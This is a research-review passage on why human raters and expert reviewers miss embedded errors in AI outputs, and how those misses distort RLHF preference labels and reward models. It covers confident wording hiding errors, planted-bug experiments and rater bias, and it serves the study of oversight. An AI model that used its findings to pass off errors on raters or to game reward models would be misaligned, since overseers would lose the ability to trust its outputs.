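Readers who miss an error may later repeat it as a fact, as in the unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe. To find out whether prior knowledge prevents this, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, gave people a general-knowledge test and, two weeks later, had them read stories that contained errors, such as a mention of Franklin inventing the light bulb. When tested again, some participants repeated errors from the stories on questions they had previously answered correctly, including ones they had answered with the highest confidence. The stories misled people about facts they had known as much as about facts they hadn't.

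Bottoms and colleagues found that people also reuse errors from distorted questions. They concluded that analyses probably underestimate the illusion when they exclude facts that people get wrong on a later quiz.

Similarly, people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

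*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) found that repeating falsehoods made them seem truer even to people who had the knowledge to reject them. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition only mattered when people had no idea whether a statement was true. In *Fact or Fake?*, Fazio describes a later study in which students became more likely to believe that the part of a plant that grows underground is the stem.

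Researchers disagree about why knowledge fails here. The 2015 paper favoured a model in which readers can judge a statement by its familiarity before they consult memory. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) refined a rival model, in which people search their memory first and rely on familiarity when they find nothing useful. The two models fitted seven existing datasets about equally well. In a new experiment with 198 people that included very implausible falsehoods, the memory-first model fitted the results much better. Repetition still made the implausible statements seem truer, but it had a smaller effect on them than on plausible ones.

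This is encouraging for blatant errors. It offers less comfort for embedded ones, since they are plausible by nature and easily go unchallenged.

### Judging truth from the start

If people don't use knowledge they have, asking them to use it might help. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, reports four experiments that tested this. In the second, 99 students read 100 statements, half of them false. Some rated how interesting each statement was, and others rated how true it was. Everyone then judged those 100 statements and 100 new ones as true or false. The table gives the share of false statements that people called true.

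| First task | Better-known facts, new | Better-known facts, repeated | Obscure facts, new | Obscure facts, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | 46% | 56% | 55% | 67% |
| Rating truth | 46% | 43% | 51% | 56% |

Students who first rated interest were ten percentage points more likely to accept a falsehood about a better-known fact if they had already seen that falsehood. Among students who first rated truth, repetition made no reliable difference for better-known facts. It still had an effect for obscure facts, presumably because the students had nothing in memory to check them against.

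The apparent difference between known and obscure facts could have been chance in this experiment, which estimated what the students knew from other people's quiz results. The third experiment tested each student's own knowledge and confirmed the pattern, and the fourth found that it lasted over a two-day gap. The benefit is modest. After the interest task in the third experiment, repetition raised the rating of known falsehoods from 2.66 to 2.95 on a six-point scale, so on average people still leaned towards "false".

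The approach may carry over to more realistic material. In two experiments with 575 people, Calvillo and Smelter's *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020) found that early accuracy ratings also weakened the effect of repetition for news headlines. A warning also helps. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) found a smaller illusory truth effect when people expected falsehoods, and Brashier and colleagues put the reduction at about half. Money again seems to do little. Brashier told Nieman Lab that nothing changed even when an experiment repeatedly reminded people of a $1 bonus.

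The accuracy experiments measured what people believed later, not how many errors they caught on first reading, which is what matters most to a company collecting ratings. The same habit could plausibly improve both, but that is an inference.

### Predictions for raters

The findings lead to the following predictions. Except where they say otherwise, they concern errors that a rater has the knowledge to recognise.

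1. Raters will prefer some responses containing errors that they could correct if someone asked them directly. Duke students in a study Fazio describes missed the error in 41% of distorted questions, and the researchers counted only students who later showed that they knew the fact.

2. Bonuses for accuracy will make raters more cautious but will hardly raise their detection rate. With up to €12 at stake, Speckmann and Unkelbach's students gave fewer illusory answers without giving more correct ones.

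3. Specialists will catch more errors in their own field than outside it, but they will still miss some that they would find obvious in an exam. Cantor and Marsh's graduate students did so even when the error was in bold and underlined.

4. As a model improves and its errors become rarer, raters will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Bottoms and colleagues found higher detection when errors were common. Mixing in planted errors might therefore keep raters alert.

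5. Raters will miss a wrong detail more often if it is closely related to the right one, or if they have often seen it in the same context. Houston should slip through more often than Paris, as Van Oostendorp's two experiments suggest.

6. Raters will catch more errors in the main point of a sentence than in its background. The same wrong date should be easier to spot in "The launch took place on 17 July" than in "After the launch on 17 July, the crew checked their instruments". Brédart and Modolo's statements and Baker and Wagner's passages both support this.

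7. Adding correct, relevant detail around an error will make raters less likely to notice it. Barton and Sanford's burial question is the best evidence. If this holds for longer texts, a response could gain twice from a thorough explanation, because raters like the detail and also miss more of the errors.

8. Clear formatting may lower the detection rate slightly. This is the weakest prediction on the list, given the small samples behind Song and Schwarz's result and the failure of similar claims about fonts.

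9. A false claim that appears in several responses will become more believable to the rater who reads them all. Raters often compare responses from the same model, which may repeat a mistake, so the illusory truth effect could build up within a single task.

10. Raters who judge whether claims are true before they choose the better response will resist repeated falsehoods better, but only where they know the facts. Brashier and colleagues' experiments support this for later belief. Whether the habit also makes raters notice more errors on first reading is less certain.

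### How far trivia questions carry over

These effects are unlikely to be the same size for raters. A trivia question is one sentence with at most one error, while the Apollo response is two hundred words long and makes dozens of claims. In a longer text, raters have less attention for each claim and more supporting detail surrounds any error, so the detection rate should be lower. But a rater who catches one error may read the rest more suspiciously.

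Raters also know their job is to evaluate, which should make them more watchful than people answering trivia questions. But they are probably less watchful than Baker and Wagner's readers, who only had to look for errors, because raters have to weigh accuracy against helpfulness, tone and structure.

Comparing two responses could help raters notice errors in a way that the laboratory studies don't capture. If one response says the rocket left from Florida and the other says Houston, the contradiction may prompt the rater to think about which is right. This won't help if both responses contain the same error, or if only one mentions the launch site. Raters can also often search the web, whereas participants in the trivia experiments were usually told not to look anything up.

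The research on knowledge neglect also leaves out errors that a rater lacks the knowledge to recognise. When asked everyday trivia questions directly, people in Speckmann and Unkelbach's samples gave the correct name or term only about 70% of the time. A rater who knew 70% of the relevant facts and caught half of the errors about them would catch 35% of all errors, not counting any found by searching or guessing. If the same rater knew only 30% of the facts on a specialised topic, they would catch 15%.

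## Do people who review AI outputs miss embedded errors?

People who review AI outputs miss many embedded errors, even when they are professionals working in their own field. A clear example comes from medicine, where doctors have begun using AI to draft replies to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from invented patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained a significant error. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician dealt with all four.

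Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one about the child.

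Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four physicians must have read each faulty draft closely enough to edit it and still left the error in.

Primary care physicians almost certainly know the warning signs of a blood clot, so missing them looks like knowledge neglect. Missing the vaccination error could equally reflect a knowledge gap, because the guidance changed often, or a skipped check, because a physician could have looked it up. To know for certain, the researchers would have had to test each physician on the relevant facts.

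The clot and the child's illness also differ from the Moses question because much of the problem was information the draft left out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), which evaluated an AI tool for summarising patient records, concluded that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. This makes sense, since a reader has no wrong word to notice and has to think of what should have been there.

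In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. This is plausible, but the study can't show it because every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts.

### Wrong advice and experience

A randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician tested 44 physicians who had 20 hours of AI literacy training. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into one group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the errors appeared in three of the six cases, and the group that received them averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other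 group. Correct suggestions may have raised the other group's scores, which would explain some of the gap. The trial had no untrained physicians, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

Experience seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

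| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had correct advice on the images in the middle column, so that column doesn't show how well they would have done alone, and the drop isn't necessarily knowledge neglect. They were also judging images and a single suggested rating, which is quite different from finding one wrong detail in a page of text.

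Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

### Did the reviewers know better?

A group that works without AI gives researchers a rough measure of what people know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used such a group and chose questions that AI models tend to get wrong. Many were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it. With AI, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, while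 confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

Most people lacked the knowledge they needed, since they usually couldn't give the right answer even without AI. But some who would have answered correctly on their own must have accepted the wrong advice, or accuracy could not have fallen so far. This is fairly good evidence that people, as a group, fail to use what they know, but it doesn't show which individuals knew the answer.

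*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports a similar comparison with reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. The three experiments had 1,372 participants, who could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Compared with working without the assistant, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, so many of the extra mistakes probably happened because people accepted the assistant's answer without checking it.

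Both studies also tested incentives, with more encouraging results than for the Moses illusion. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the AI less, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI. In the third puzzle experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, because people learned from it that the assistant could be wrong. Few raters get such feedback, since the company usually doesn't know the right answer either.

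The wrong answers in these two studies weren't embedded in otherwise correct text. A participant who doubted the AI knew exactly what to doubt, whereas a rater also has to find the faulty part.

### Programmers and planted bugs

OpenAI gave its contractors that harder task. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people and language models could find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, mostly short pieces of Python.

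First, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had just found it in a code review. The researchers gave them access to a model that criticised code and asked them to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors didn't always meet this requirement, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They came from the pool of people who helped train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task, though they declined only 4%. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, compared with the three minutes that some of Google's raters had for a response.

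The contractors still caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either ordinary ChatGPT, which the researchers just asked for a critique, or CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they had trained for the task. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely beat the models, but that these contractors were typical of the ones OpenAI used. Models have improved enormously since then, so the contractors' misses are now more interesting than the models' lead.

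McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques and found three main reasons for the difference. The most important was that the contractors made fewer comments when they worked without AI help. They also sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

Unfamiliarity with libraries is clearly a knowledge gap. The shorter reviews are harder to interpret. A contractor who stopped after finding two problems may have skipped a check, such as running the code on an unusual input, or may have read past a bug that would have been obvious on its own. The researchers didn't test what each contractor knew, so the study can't separate these explanations. It does show that an experienced reviewer with nearly an hour and the means to run the code can still miss a lot.

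The contractors' performance does not measure how often raters miss ordinary bugs, because people deliberately made the planted bugs subtle. The researchers also used naturally occurring bugs, but a rater had already noticed each of these during normal work, so they were easier than average to find. Neither set could include an ordinary bug that nobody had noticed.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques on the natural bugs 63% of the time, but OpenAI's paper and announcement differ on what those critiques were compared with. The paper's abstract lists human critiques, while the announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), lists ChatGPT's.

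### Catches and false alarms

CriticGPT also learned from human ratings, although people can miss the bugs it was meant to find. To get around this, contractors inserted bugs into code and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what they had inserted, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model for CriticGPT.

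Raters agreed more about the quality of critiques when they could see a description of the known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code, for which raters had no such description, did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the lower agreement caused the difference. People seem to find it hard to judge whether a critique has identified the right problem unless they already know what the problem is.

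CriticGPT often complained about bugs that didn't exist. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also to include a false or trivial complaint. To adjust this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A higher λ favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another has a score of 1.4 and criticises five. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique wins. If λ is 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, and the long one wins. (These numbers are invented.)

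The researchers didn't know which balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training. A missed bug can lead a rater to reward faulty code, and OpenAI found that invented bugs sometimes led raters to punish good code. To find the best balance, the researchers would have had to collect separate ratings for each one and train a model on them, which was too expensive.

OpenAI also tested people and CriticGPT together by giving contractors a critique from the model to edit. The contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone. OpenAI reports that a second contractor preferred the assisted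 critiques to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

So the contractors were quite good at rejecting false complaints, and the model was better at finding problems. For a given number of false complaints, the teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than the model alone did at any setting of λ. The experiment measured the quality of critiques, not whether assisted raters then chose better responses. Later experiments on AI assistance have examined that question more directly.

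### Work that had already passed

McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT critique a large number of responses from ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the response with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" responses without a critique, the new rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time.

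The two figures come from differently selected samples, so they don't show that the critiques helped people find four times as many errors. The 24% covers only responses that CriticGPT had flagged. If it had flagged 250 out of 1,000 responses rated flawless, contractors would have marked down 60 of them, which is 6% of the full thousand and no more than the second contractors found without help. If it had flagged half the responses, contractors would have marked down 12% of the total.

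A lower second rating doesn't prove that the first rater missed an error. The raters may have disagreed about how much a fault mattered, and some contractors may have been persuaded by a critique that described a problem that wasn't there. The audit shows that first raters marked at least some responses in the training data as flawless despite faults that another contractor considered serious, but it can't show why they did so.

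Text summaries provide clearer evidence, because a reviewer can compare a summary with its source. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,650 examples from DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had judged whether summaries matched their sources. They asked a language model to suggest as many possible errors as it could, then checked the suggestions themselves.

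Of 500 summaries labeled consistent with the source in DeFacto, 128 (about a quarter) contained inconsistencies. The researchers also discarded some examples because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, and 284 of the 500 kept their "consistent" label. Across the whole dataset, the number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

One of their examples is about Apollo 11. According to the source text, Neil Armstrong was 38 and Buzz Aldrin was 39, and they landed four days after launching on 16 July. In the summary, both men are 39 and they land on 16 July. Readers can catch these errors by checking the source, without knowing anything about space travel.

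Gaps in world knowledge therefore can't explain the missed errors in DeFacto, although some annotators may have misunderstood a source. The misses look more like skipped checks, where the annotator didn't compare every detail, or shallow processing, where the annotator compared the texts but accepted a rough match. The standard was also strict enough that a summary could count as inconsistent for adding a footballer's first name that the source didn't mention, even if the name was right. Some of the 128 summaries may therefore have contained nothing that would mislead a reader.

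Reviewers also mark things that aren't errors. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers highlight errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The crowdworkers had all passed a qualification task and could compare the texts with the underlying data. The researchers then judged a sample of 108 of the crowdworkers' marks.

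| Verdict on the crowdworker's mark | Number of marks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partially correct | 4 |
| Wrong category of error | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

Fewer than half the marks were fully correct. The 17 in the wrong category are less worrying, since the crowdworker may well have noticed a real problem and mislabeled it. But the 31 incorrect marks, more than a quarter of the total, flagged errors that didn't exist. This comparison doesn't show how many errors the crowdworkers missed, or why, but it is a reason to be careful with studies that treat human marks as the truth. The researchers found that the task was difficult for language models too.

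### Confident wording

A response's tone can affect whether people notice its errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. They added hidden instructions that made some responses cautious and uncertain, and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

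| Tone of the responses | Share with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most, and the most errors in the cautious responses, which contained the fewest partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. If the researchers' figures are correct, crowdworkers reported about a fifth of the errors in ordinary responses and less than a tenth of those in assertive ones.

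Those fractions only approximate detection rates. Some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms, and the researchers checked fewer responses than the crowdworkers did. The researchers also combined several people's marks by taking the most common answer, so an error that only one person noticed could be missing from the total. They knew what they were studying when they made their own judgements. Still, these problems alone seem unlikely to reverse the order of the crowdworkers' figures.

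The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts using Google or Wikipedia, so many of the missed errors must have come from skipped checks. The pay helps explain why. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of responses, which worked out at more than £13 an hour for the typical worker. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes reading two responses and checking each for seven types of error. Knowledge neglect probably also contributed, but the researchers didn't ask what the crowdworkers already knew.

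Crowdworkers' general impressions also seem to have affected their judgement of the facts. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression may have made them see errors that weren't there, so a good one could plausibly make people overlook real errors.

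The complexity of the wording made much less difference. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowdworkers therefore reported a similar fraction of the errors in both.

### Experts checking harder work

In most of these studies, reviewers checked text that a competent person could verify in a few minutes. Experts now review AI work that would take days to check properly, and several have disclosed how much they left unchecked.

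In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written peer reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some of the AI reviews criticised the code behind a paper. One scientist wrote of such a criticism, "I didn't manually go through the code to verify the claim." Another thought a criticism seemed correct but hadn't read all the code and couldn't be certain. Others checked criticisms with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. These examples don't show how often the scientists' verdicts were wrong.

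In August 2026, OpenAI announced AI-generated proofs of ten mathematical results. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the proofs and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. This is unsurprising, because the AI had also written the proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Because there were so few errors to find, the audit provides almost no evidence about how many a human reviewer would miss.

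Sienicki and Sienicki describe a false alarm. A reviewer objected to a formula in the proof about quantum games because it seemed to use the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. In the original formula, a bar over one symbol indicated failure, but software had dropped the bar while extracting the text from a PDF. The objection was reasonable for the formula the reviewer saw, and they report that it was later withdrawn.

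Several reviewers also accepted parts of a proof without rederiving them. One recommended major revisions to a chapter on geometry because some of its steps were too compressed to check fully. Sienicki and Sienicki label such cases "verification incomplete", which seems more useful than making the reviewer call the proof right or wrong. Raters comparing chatbot responses rarely have the option to choose such a label.

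In First Proof, an earlier OpenAI exercise, experts may have been too generous at first. OpenAI considered one of the AI's attempts likely to be correct, but reassessed it after specialists and the wider mathematical community criticized it.

### How the predictions fare

The table compares these findings with the ten predictions from the reading research. "Supported" means that the evidence is consistent with the prediction, not that anyone has tested it on raters choosing between two responses.

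| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raters will prefer some responses with errors they could correct if asked | Supported, indirectly | Physicians missed familiar warning signs, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people managed alone |
| 2. Bonuses will make raters cautious but hardly raise detection | Unsupported | Incentives made people both more cautious and more accurate when the AI was wrong |
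| 3. Specialists will catch more errors in their field but still miss some | Supported | Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but still followed many |
| 4. Raters will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer | Untested | Biro and colleagues suggested this but didn't vary how common errors were |
| 5. Closely related wrong details will slip through more often | Untested | None |
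| 6. Errors in the background of a sentence will slip through more often | Untested | None |
| 7. Correct detail around an error will help to hide it | Untested | None |
| 8. Clear formatting will lower detection slightly | Untested | Hosking and colleagues varied tone and complexity, but not formatting |
| 9. Repeated false claims will become more believable | Untested | None |
| 10. Judging truth first will help raters who know the facts | Untested | Nobody compared detection with and without this step |

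The result on bonuses is the most surprising. Speckmann and Unkelbach's students responded with more caution, mostly by skipping questions, while people with an AI assistant could also become more accurate by relying on it less. Bonuses may help more when someone is following a doubtful source than when they don't notice a wrong word. If so, the original prediction could still hold for a rater who overlooks the Houston error.

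The prediction about specialists has better support, but the studies compared people with different amounts of experience. None followed Cantor and Marsh in comparing the same experts inside and outside their own field.

OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it improves, which would make them harder to catch regardless of how rare they are. A fair test of whether rarity itself makes errors harder to catch would keep the errors the same and change only how often they appear. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after a model had gone through feedback training, but they didn't vary how common the errors were.

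Hosking and colleagues come closest to testing whether judging truth first helps. Their crowdworkers had to consider factual accuracy explicitly and still reported only a small fraction of the errors, so asking about accuracy is not enough by itself. The crowdworkers' overall scores also matched their error marks more closely than did the scores of people who hadn't looked for errors. But each crowdworker supplied both the marks and the score, so some of that match would have appeared anyway.

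Most of the untested predictions concern how the response is worded. To test them, researchers would need several versions of the same response that vary, for example, whether the error is in a main or subordinate clause, or how much correct detail surrounds it. They could then ask raters to choose between responses and quiz them on the facts afterwards. A second group could take only the quiz, to show what people know before reading the error.

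## How do missed errors distort preference labels and the reward model?

A missed error affects training when it changes which response a rater prefers. The harm depends partly on how many choices are wrong, but more on whether the wrong choices favour one kind of response, such as well-written text with a false detail. Such mistakes do not cancel out across many labels, as random ones mostly do.

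### Random mistakes and systematic misses

Suppose a careful rater would prefer response A with probability p, but raters record the opposite of what they meant in a fraction e of cases, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The share of labels that favour A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If p is 90% and raters flip 20% of labels, 74% of the labels still favour A. If they flip 40%, the share falls to 58%. As long as the flip rate e is below one half, most labels still favour the better response, and enough of them will reveal the right order. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information about which response is better.

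A rater who misses an embedded error isn't choosing at random, but judging everything else about the responses, such as their clarity and detail. Take a correct response A and a response B with one embedded error, like the two Apollo responses. Let d be the detection rate, here the share of raters who notice the error in B. Suppose that those who notice prefer A 95% of the time, and those who don't prefer B 60% of the time because it reads better. Then

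P(A preferred) = 0.95d + 0.40(1 − d) = 0.40 + 0.55d.

B wins if d is below about 0.18. If B's writing is more appealing, so that 80% of the raters who miss the error prefer it, the formula becomes 0.20 + 0.75d and B wins if d is below 0.40. The table shows both cases and the reward gap (A's reward minus B's) that the Bradley–Terry formula would assign in each. All these numbers are illustrative.

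| Detection rate | A's share if 60% of unnoticing raters prefer B | Reward gap | A's share if 80% of unnoticing raters prefer B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | −0.18 | 28% | −0.97 |
| One third | 58% | 0.34 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.73 | 58% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 2.94 |

Biro and colleagues found that physicians checking drafted replies caught about a third of the errors. At that rate, A still wins in the milder version, but its lead in reward is only about a ninth of what it would be if every rater noticed the error. Neater headings worth half a point would put B ahead. If raters notice less than a tenth of the errors, as Hosking and colleagues' figures suggest for assertive responses, B wins even in the milder version.

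Someone who saw only the labels could mistake these misses for random flips. Random flips would have to affect 41% of labels to lower a 95% preference for A to 58%, and 56% to lower it to 45%. A dataset can therefore have a modest average error rate and still have the wrong winner for some pairs, no matter how many labels the company collects for them.

The order reverses only if the faulty response also has something raters like. If A and B were equally well written, raters who missed the error would split evenly, and A's share would be 0.50 + 0.45d, which is a lead at any detection rate above zero.

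### What extra raters can fix

Companies often collect several judgements for each pair and take the majority. This helps when each rater is more likely than not to choose the better response. With five independent raters, a 58% chance of choosing the better response becomes a 65% chance that the majority chooses it. But a 45% chance falls to 41%, because voting amplifies whichever choice each rater is more likely to make.

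Raters probably don't miss errors independently, because they read the same words under the same instructions and some errors are hard for almost everyone to spot. In the extreme case, all the raters notice the error in a third of the pairs and none of them notice it in the rest. The average detection rate is still one third, but voting gives a worse result than it would if the misses were independent.

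| How often the majority chooses A | One rater | Five raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of unnoticing raters prefer B, independent misses | 58% | 65% | 80% |
| 60% prefer B, shared misses | 58% | 54% | 44% |
| 80% prefer B, independent misses | 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 80% prefer B, shared misses | 45% | 37% | 33% |

Real raters presumably fall between these extremes. The second row is the most troubling because a company might reasonably expect 25 raters to be safer than one.

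*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a similar bias. It hypothesises that distressing working conditions may push raters towards emotionally validating responses. Even if that is wrong, the paper's arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. If a fraction f of judgements shift by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce the shift.

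Similarity between raters also makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. Together they provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 correlation is an assumption, since nobody has measured it among people who rate chatbot responses.

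High agreement doesn't show that raters caught the errors. If a share p of raters prefer one response over another, two raters picked at random will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement is therefore 73% whether 84% of raters prefer the correct response or 84% prefer the faulty one. For comparison, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement among the raters in OpenAI's original instruction-following work.

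Automated labels can have the same problem. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) examined a system that records how it interpreted each prompt, so that anyone can reproduce its preference labels. The recorded interpretation may still be wrong, and the error then affects how every response to that prompt is labeled.

Written justifications don't seem to be a reliable check either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of short chatbot responses. On four of the 20 trials, Wu secretly swapped the responses before asking for a justification, so participants saw the one they had rejected presented as their choice. In 91% of these swaps, the participant didn't object. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the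 participant defended it as "specific and accurate".

Some participants may have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. Even so, the result suggests that raters can give a company sensible justifications for choices they never made.

### How many labels are wrong?

OpenAI's audit of responses that raters had called "flawless" suggests that missed errors reach training data, but it doesn't show how often they change the outcome of a comparison. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They had a language model write two responses, mostly about five sentences long, to each of 100 factual prompts. They then inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one response in each pair and tried not to change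 its style.

Three annotators compared every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the more accurate response in about 77% of the others. So they chose the accurate response in roughly 63% of all pairs and the faulty one in 19%.

These figures suggest that annotators noticed an error in roughly 60% of the pairs they didn't call ties. This estimate assumes that annotators who missed the errors split about evenly, as in the formula 0.50 + 0.45d, which they probably did because the two responses were similar in style. If the ties were also misses, the detection rate for all pairs was closer to 50%. Both rates are well above that of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, perhaps because annotators could compare each claim with the other response. The experiment didn't measure how often a faulty response wins when it is also better written.

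Findeis and colleagues found that some AI judges chose incorrect code more often than correct code. They paired correct solutions to difficult programming problems with incorrect solutions written by GPT-4. Judges that couldn't run the code chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time. The researchers suspect that the judges, which were also OpenAI models, favoured code that resembled their own. A majority vote among judges like these would probably have made the results worse.

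Estimates of label noise in public datasets vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and at 3.6% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and found that the model's predictions contradicted 25% of its training labels.

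A rater who disagrees with a reward model may be right. If most raters miss embedded errors and reward good structure, the reward model will learn to do the same. Its scores will then match the labels from raters who preferred the Houston response, and the label from the rater who caught the error will look wrong.

### How much damage reaches the reward model

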